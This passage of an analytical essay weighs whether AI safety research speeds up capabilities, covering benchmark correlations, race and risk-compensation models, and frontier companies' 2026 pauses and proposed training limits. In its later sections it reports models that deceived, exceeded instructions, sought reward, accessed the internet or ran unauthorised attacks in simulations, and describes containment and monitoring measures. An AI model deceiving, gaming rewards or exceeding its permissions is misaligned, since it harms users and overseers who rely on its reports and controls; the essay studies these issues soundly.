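One completed form concerns adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The method makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and much more expensive to train, so it is unlikely to speed up capabilities progress. The form still mentions that other research on adversarial training had improved language models' overall performance.

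Another form covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which people have labelled actions as morally good or bad. The games test whether an agent behaves well, but the researchers also modified a software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text faster, so that they could run their experiments in a reasonable time. They reported this as a contribution to capabilities but left the box for general goals empty, because other tools already gave similar speedups. Those existing tools make this a good use of the argument that others would have done it anyway.

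The form has two weaknesses. Researchers judge their own work, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did for Jiminy Cricket, which they helped create. The form also doesn't record how large an effect is, so a slightly faster library and a method that transforms the industry could each get one tick.

### What safety tests measure

Measuring the balance requires tests that can tell safety from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many of the usual ones can't. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They checked each safety test in three steps:

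1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination became its capability score. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
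3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at a similar level is hard to distinguish from one. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

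| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions, used to study oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Unequal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
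| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge, but they also flattered users more and did better on tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behavior do, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring how closely each test tracks capability.

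Even the choice of formula can matter. If a model says it is *c* confident and is right a fraction *a* of the time, a common measure called the Brier score gives it an average error of

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term measures calibration, while the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.24, and one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an error of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model scores much better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that leaves out the second term.

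These correlations are across different models, so they don't show what any particular safety method does. A researcher might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it more honest, without making it more capable. The study does show that a higher score on such a benchmark isn't enough to prove a gain in safety, because a larger model would probably have scored higher too. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

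### Later studies of safety tests

Two studies from 2026 support part of this result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and got usable results from 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful or harmless requests measured something more distinct.

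The bias results appear to conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, who found most bias benchmarks fairly independent of capability. Part of the difference comes from how researchers score BBQ, a popular bias test. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so a simple accuracy score partly measures reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that this score agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias in recent commercial releases.

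Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, often agreed more than benchmarks meant to test the same thing. Some of the correlations in the 2024 study could therefore come from similar test formats.

The connection with capability is less consistent for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' capability, measured by two knowledge tests, with their behavior. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability barely correlated with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers added about 20 more models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is very stable.

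Models of similar capability also differed in safety depending on which company made them. This is consistent with companies' training choices affecting safety, but there were too few models per company to prove it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, similarly reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. There is therefore still room for safety research that improves safety beyond what greater capability brings.

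A good score on a safety benchmark can also mean very little. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main measure. Even a perfect test of behaviour might not measure how dangerous a model is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 at most tasks, but people might judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design weapons.

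### Is it worth avoiding?

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano objected that avoiding all safety work that adds to capabilities would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored its effect on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. If the same number joined capabilities research instead, he expected a speedup of only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

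A 1% speedup over ten years brings superintelligence about five weeks closer. In the version of Soares's model where each lost month reduces the chance of a good outcome by about 0.2 percentage points, that speedup reduces it by roughly a quarter of a point. If a tenth of the world's AI researchers couldn't improve safety by more than that in a decade, their work would have little value even without the speedup.

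But an average can hide a few large effects. Habryka's estimates imply that reinforcement learning from human feedback alone brought powerful AI four to eight weeks closer, about the same as the total effect of ten years of safety research under Christiano's figure. If Habryka is right, a few methods may cause most of the harm. That would be a reason to examine commercially promising methods closely, but not to discourage everything that might make a model slightly better.

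Christiano also disliked judging projects by the ratio of safety to capability. He preferred ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress to one unit of safety progress with none, although the second project has the better ratio. His alternative was to subtract the harm:

value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

*X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The larger project is better if *X* is less than 9.

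Hendrycks replied that people shouldn't rely on such calculations when choosing what to work on. The effects are uncertain, researchers have strong incentives to build better models, and people are good at persuading themselves that their favourite project does more good than harm. He thought a rule that research must measurably avoid improving general capabilities would work better for a large field.

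They also disagreed about what counts as capabilities. Hendrycks counted skills that make a model more intelligent in general. He accepted that safer products sell better, but thought the extra sales sped up AI much less than direct capabilities work did. Christiano noted that false statements and unreliable behaviour were keeping companies from using AI in many products, so research that fixed them could be worth a lot of money without making models any cleverer. Hendrycks's definition is easier to measure, but Christiano's broader one is better for estimating when superintelligence will arrive, because money pays for chips and researchers.

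Christiano did agree with Hendrycks on one important case. He opposed building larger models sooner just to study their safety problems, because most of the easy discoveries could still be made later. In the meantime, researchers could do what was possible with existing models and prepare for the next ones.

### Judging research by its methods or its aims

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks it is often too hard to sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research*, he points out that great discoveries tend to have unplanned consequences. Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may consider most existing work useless or harmful. And much AI research belongs on neither side, because it improves performance on a narrow task and is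 unlikely to affect anything else.

Ngo therefore looks at how people do the research, using two scales. The first runs from average behaviour to worst-case behaviour. Most AI research tries to make models do better on average, while alignment researchers want to prevent rare but terrible behaviour, which a model might show only when it expects nobody to notice. The second scale runs from engineering (making things work) to science (understanding them). Ngo especially values research on what happens inside a model, and he compares researchers who study only its behaviour to the 1950s psychologists who refused to study the mind. He defines alignment research as work close to the worst-case and scientific ends of the scales, and capabilities research as work close to the opposite ends.

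One commenter preferred to define alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI aligned. Researchers know their own goals better than they can predict the effects of their work. Ngo objected that this definition would count building a frontier model as alignment research if somebody did it mainly to study alignment. It might also exclude Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks if he turned out to be motivated mostly by curiosity. Ngo worried that grants would go to people who expressed the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that funders should judge the research itself, and had meant the definition as advice to researchers choosing what to do.

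Ngo's scales are more useful for estimating the effect of a discovery, which doesn't depend on the discoverer's intentions. But they can still give the wrong answer. A better understanding of what happens inside models might help companies design more capable ones, as a participant in Christiano's discussion with Hendrycks feared. Another researcher suggested asking whether an approach is likely to advance capabilities without solving alignment. If so, it is a poor choice even if its methods look right.

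### When safety research makes a launch more likely

Safety research that adds nothing to capability could still do harm if it led a company to release an AI that it would otherwise have held back. One writer on LessWrong gave two reasons why a company might hold back a powerful AI. The AI might fail too often to be profitable (a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies won't sell), or the company's own staff might fear that it will kill them. Safety research could remove either obstacle before the AI is safe enough for everyone else. The company might then launch it anyway, because it would get much of the profit, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are outside the company.

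The effect depends on two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(launch) × P(catastrophe | launch)

If there is a 40% chance of a launch and a launch would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 20%. Suppose safety research lowers the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe to 45%, but makes the company so confident that the chance of a launch rises to 50%. The total risk rises to 22.5%. If the research had lowered the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe to 30%, the total risk would have fallen to 15%, despite the more likely launch.

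The writer thought that safety research was most likely to do harm under these conditions:

- alignment is very hard, and the people in charge don't realise it;
- a system is either safe or fatal, so partial progress barely reduces the danger;
- AI seems safe until a sudden jump in ability makes it dangerous;
- the research fixes today's failures but doesn't help with superintelligence.

If companies would have done the same safety research themselves, doing it for them may mainly free some of their money for capabilities research. But if alignment is only moderately hard and today's methods are on the right track, extra safety research looks very good. The writer favoured continuing it despite the uncertainty, because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one.

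### Spending safety on risk

Economists call it risk compensation when people use a safer system more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence is especially strong for NASCAR, an American form of motor racing, where a little more speed can win a race.

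In theory, a safety improvement can lead people to take on more risk than it removes. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements increased the number of crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later ones made each flight much safer, and pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

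A simple model applies this reasoning to an AI company. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the company then chooses how much capability, *C*, to deploy. The chance that everyone survives is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company maximises

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

where *k* is the value the company places on life without AI, compared with dying in a catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if safety work is too low to make any deployment worthwhile. The table sets *k* at 1. Its last two columns change the model, first by supposing that nobody gains anything from capability above 3, and then by supposing that competition forces the company to deploy exactly 3 whatever the risk.

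| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of survival | With no gain above 3 | With capability forced to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 97% | 97% |

In the basic model, every increase in safety work makes the company better off by its own standards but lowers the chance of survival. If there is a limit to what people can gain, as with flying, safety work lowers the chance of survival at first but raises it later. If capability doesn't respond to risk, safety work always helps.

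AI companies could gain a great deal from more capability, so they are more like racing drivers than airline pilots. But they are already building powerful AI without knowing how to make a superintelligence safe, partly because they fear that rivals will build one first. To the extent that they would go ahead anyway, the last column is the better guide, and safety research is less likely to backfire.

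Mistakes about safety make the problem worse. If the company thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses a capability of 7 when the true amount of safety work is 4. The chance of survival is then 17% instead of 47%. A company might also respond to outside safety work by doing less of its own, but the model doesn't include this effect.

### Gambles that suit one country

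The 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites shows how self-interest can lead to a similar result. If *d* is the yearly risk of some other disaster and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger from AI, the best time to launch is when that danger has fallen to

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes and the danger from AI falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch the AI when that danger is just under 1%. But a government may care mainly about its own survival. If it faces a 1% chance each year of destruction by a nuclear rival, it should launch the AI when the danger is still almost 9%. A safety technique could therefore make AI safe enough for that government to launch, but not nearly safe enough for the rest of the world.

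Suppose the danger today is 12%, and someone publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%. The government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about three years and launched when the danger fell to just under 9%, so publishing has made the world slightly safer.

The answer changes if diplomats might use those three years to negotiate an agreement under which everyone waits to launch until the best time for humanity, about 24 years from today. The total risk, including other disasters during the wait, would then be a little over 3%, compared with about 9% if the government launched alone after three years. If the chance of such an agreement is better than about one in six, publishing the technique does more harm than good. In this model, the technique can do harm only if waiting offers a real chance of something better than the same government launching later.

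### Could successful alignment be dangerous?

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that work on alignment can make a catastrophe more likely even if it succeeds. He worries most about the power that superintelligence would provide, whether people or the AI itself used it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One company's AI may refuse, but armies, open-source developers and other companies will want AI with different limits. People can also remove safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

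Nielsen's argument builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some cheap and simple technology may be able to destroy humanity. Besides engineered viruses, Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones and might escape the immune defences of many species. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, but superintelligence could find it much sooner and make it available to people with little expertise.

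Nielsen thinks alignment research brings that moment closer because customers and governments are more willing to accept AI that behaves well. Companies therefore pay for this kind of safety, but they have much less reason to pay for stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. He compares alignment to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, who probably needs strong arms but will swim worse if that is all they train. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

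Nielsen also considers replies to his argument. One is that people have usually allowed new technologies and dealt with the problems as they appeared, and superintelligence could help them do so again. Another is that although individuals now have far more destructive power than they did in 5000 BCE, laws and institutions have improved too. He answers that institutions may not adapt quickly enough this time, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

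His argument can be expressed using two probabilities, that alignment succeeds and that the world then survives the technologies aligned AI makes possible. If they are 50% and 80%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 40%. Alignment research that raises the first to 60% does harm only if it lowers the second below about 67%. AI arriving a few weeks earlier probably wouldn't lower it that much, so the strong claim about alignment researchers depends on whether they have sped up AI far more than Christiano thinks.

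Nielsen's argument is stronger on the question of what the next researcher should work on, since companies already pay for much of the alignment work. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern AI and defend itself. By that test, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could be worth more than another way to make a chatbot trustworthy.

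## Does it help if safety-minded companies lead?

Nielsen's test counts against almost anything that makes an AI company more powerful. Many founders of the leading companies took nearly the opposite view. They thought somebody would build superintelligence anyway, so the world would be safer if those in the lead took the danger seriously. On this view, capabilities research can make a good outcome more likely just by helping a safety-minded company.

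### The argument for a careful leader

The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not careful people take part, because the rewards are so large.
2. A careful company with a lead can spend it on safety, in the kind of pause that Bostrom favours.
3. Leading companies influence everyone else. Rivals copy their practices, and governments listen to them when writing laws.
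4. Safety researchers need the strongest models, and outsiders rarely get enough access to study them closely.

A safety-minded company needs to be ahead of everyone else only if it hopes to use its lead time for safety work. A close second can still study powerful models, set an example and advise governments. Even if somebody will certainly build superintelligence one day, a new company may make that happen sooner.

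OpenAI's founders worried about the race from the beginning. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) traces the company's founding in 2015 to the fear that AI might escape human control. The founders thought a non-profit could be trusted to build AI more than Google, which sought profit and had the leading laboratory at the time. *An Open Letter*, which defends the non-profit's control of OpenAI, quotes Greg Brockman, now the company's president, as saying that the goal was for general AI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. OpenAI later decided that the safest course was to release the technology widely and quickly, so that people could get used to it and find its flaws. This gave the company a safety reason for fast, wide releases, which a commercial company would want anyway.

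Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the research argument. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They believed that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having AIs debate each other, work only on large models. They also thought that if large models were very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it. Customer access wouldn't be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it. Christiano's experience supports part of this argument, since the methods he wanted to build on human feedback worked poorly with GPT-3.

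Anthropic didn't want its safety research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want careful researchers to be stuck with systems far behind the frontier. It generally kept its capabilities research unpublished. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If alignment proved practically impossible, Anthropic would warn the world and help its institutions prevent the development of dangerous AI. It would act as if alignment might be impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

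Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found this unpersuasive. In notes on the essay titled *Anthropic*, he objected that it didn't discuss incentives. He argued that the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all have strong reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed much more support. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

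### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects teams that would all rather avoid a disaster. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions matter:

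P(disaster) = 1 − *s* of the winner

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks, so a team gains little by taking risks when *µ* is large.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 risk, which costs it 0.005. The cut is worth making, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the cost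 are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although either team would have taken full precautions if it had been alone. In general, each team chooses

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-best:

*s* of the winner = lead / *e*

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so its victory would be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team, so it doesn't race. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would have a reason to race.

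This result supports the claim that a lead improves safety, but it also means that the same advance can help or harm depending on who makes it. When *e* is 1, an advance that adds 0.1 to the leader's ability lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If the second team makes the same advance and stays second, the chance rises by ten percentage points. Helping a company that is behind therefore makes this race more dangerous, unless the company overtakes the leader and gains a bigger lead.

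The table gives the chance of disaster for different races, all with *µ* equal to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, and less enmity between teams makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risks. If everyone's ability is public, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how many precautions it has to give up to stay ahead.

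The danger falls sharply if ability matters more. With two hostile teams and *µ* equal to 4, the three risks are 0%, 8% and 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest directing research towards kinds of AI where recklessness brings little advantage. They also suggest merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing to stop the race to the bottom.

The model generously assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety if it is willing to fall behind, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. It also assumes that teams know how much safety they are giving up, whereas a real company could choose what it believes is a safety level of 0.9 and be badly wrong. The model does explain why good intentions may not be enough, because every team in it wants to avoid disaster.

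### What the companies did with their position

By late 2026, Anthropic was leading the field it had once been reluctant to speed up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the essay complains that the company never clearly acknowledged that its policy had changed. *Core views* says that Anthropic did not want to speed up capabilities, though it doesn't promise that the company would stay second.

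Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), this was a record, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. But on 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied the record, so Anthropic's lead had lasted eight days, which left almost no time to use it for safety work.

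Anthropic may have a longer lead in private. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company has disclosed results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, so outsiders can't easily tell which company is ahead.

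Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case on a "Race to the Top" rather than on being first. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few people have named a practice, those companies nearly always take more interest in it. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

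Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, likes the recruitment example but thinks the strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks the better practices don't make up for the racing. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees. That makes it harder to justify record-breaking releases on the grounds that they might spread good practices.

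OpenAI provides the clearest examples of a leading company pausing its own work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes the company then made. Frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

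During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

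Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit, particularly because the announcement came a day before its annual developer event and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But he thinks it is negligent to leave such decisions to a private company, since a rival could use the delay to release something worse. OpenAI's standards also weren't obviously strict. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and it planned to keep using the cancelled model's base for future versions.

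These decisions show that a leading company can stop briefly without dropping out of the race. Less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, OpenAI had a model that roughly tied the record. Bengio had made a similar point in September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, telling governments not to accept that companies were trapped in a race. He said the companies had promised to slow down if they could, and they could, but nobody should count on it. But an eleven-day pause adds very little time for alignment research. The pause mainly improved containment, and OpenAI made those improvements after its models had misbehaved, so this was closer to an emergency repair than to a planned use of a lead.

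### Limits that every company would accept

A company could be careful without having a lead if it could rely on its rivals to slow down too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

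OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one such tool on 22 November. He wanted companies to agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens (small pieces of text), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A better predictor has a lower loss. If *p* is always a half, the loss is 0.69.

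*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68–0.7. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when people are testing them. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

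Altman and Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company has to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from being left behind. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

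Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks it would make a poor limit by itself, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to seek reward in Højmark's study, so a limit on pretraining alone might slow the race but make the winning model harder to trust.

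Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a certain word a probability of a quarter. If the first treats the word as a single token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the second divides it into two tokens and gives each a probability of a half, its loss per token is 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per word or per character would fix this particular problem.

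Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within a perplexity limit. They think a perplexity limit would still be good and could be part of an ideal system, but that other ways of slowing down would be better. A limit on computing power has weaknesses too. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including models that advanced the frontier.

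In the race model, a promise to take precautions isn't enough. Suppose the two hostile teams in the first example agree to take full precautions. If one of them secretly cuts its safety by 0.01, it gains about 0.010 from extra wins and loses only 0.005 from extra risk. An agreement therefore needs inspectors, or penalties larger than the gain from cheating. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors.

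However, inspection makes companies more open, and in the model, knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this conflict and noted that secrecy can also destroy the trust that agreements need. Inspectors might see more than they publish, but then the public has to trust them. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk but can't check most of the reasons for them.

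### More racers, or better ones?

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later founded Anthropic. Critics conclude that each attempt to make the AI race safer added another company to it. Both companies also made AI look more promising to competitors, most obviously when ChatGPT set off a wave of investment.

Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, but the same calculation can include a team that always takes full precautions. The table does this for teams that don't know any team's ability, with *µ* and *e* both set to 1. An "ordinary" team cuts its safety whenever that benefits it.

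| Race without the new company | What the new company does | Disaster without it | Disaster with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary team | A careful team joins | 0% | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | A careful team replaces one of them | 50% | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | A careful team joins | 50% | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams | Another ordinary team joins | 50% | 67% |

A careful company does the most good when it replaces a less careful one. If it joins a race between two ordinary teams, it makes almost no difference, because it wins only about 4% of the time. If it challenges a team that had no rival, it makes the world less safe, because the established team starts cutting corners on safety to stay ahead. A company founded to be careful that gives in to competitive pressure has the same effect as any other additional competitor.

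The effect of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what would have happened without them. Google might have kept a long lead and moved slowly, in which case the new companies probably made the race more dangerous. But Meta or some other company might have discovered the value of large language models a little later and raced Google anyway. Each new company also attracted researchers and money that might otherwise have gone to a less careful one, so it may have partly replaced a competitor instead of only adding one. Pauses, safety research and benchmark records can show how careful the two companies are, but not which other companies would have raced without them.

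Defenders of the companies say the model leaves out their most important effect. When the heads of leading AI companies warn that AI could kill everyone, politicians and the public find it much harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Leaders who thought the risk was nonsense would probably have reassured governments instead. On this view, Altman and Amodei made even a worldwide halt more likely, although neither was campaigning for one. Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 and asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Bengio used the warnings in his own speech to the Council, saying that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution.

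The warnings are also less convincing because they come from people who profit from AI. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and responded by pointing to dangerous behaviour that independent experts had confirmed. Critics of the companies add that impressive AI would have alarmed people whoever built it, and that well-known scientists could have raised the alarm without running a company. They argue that OpenAI changed minds mainly by showing people what its GPT models could do, and that this also brought the danger closer.

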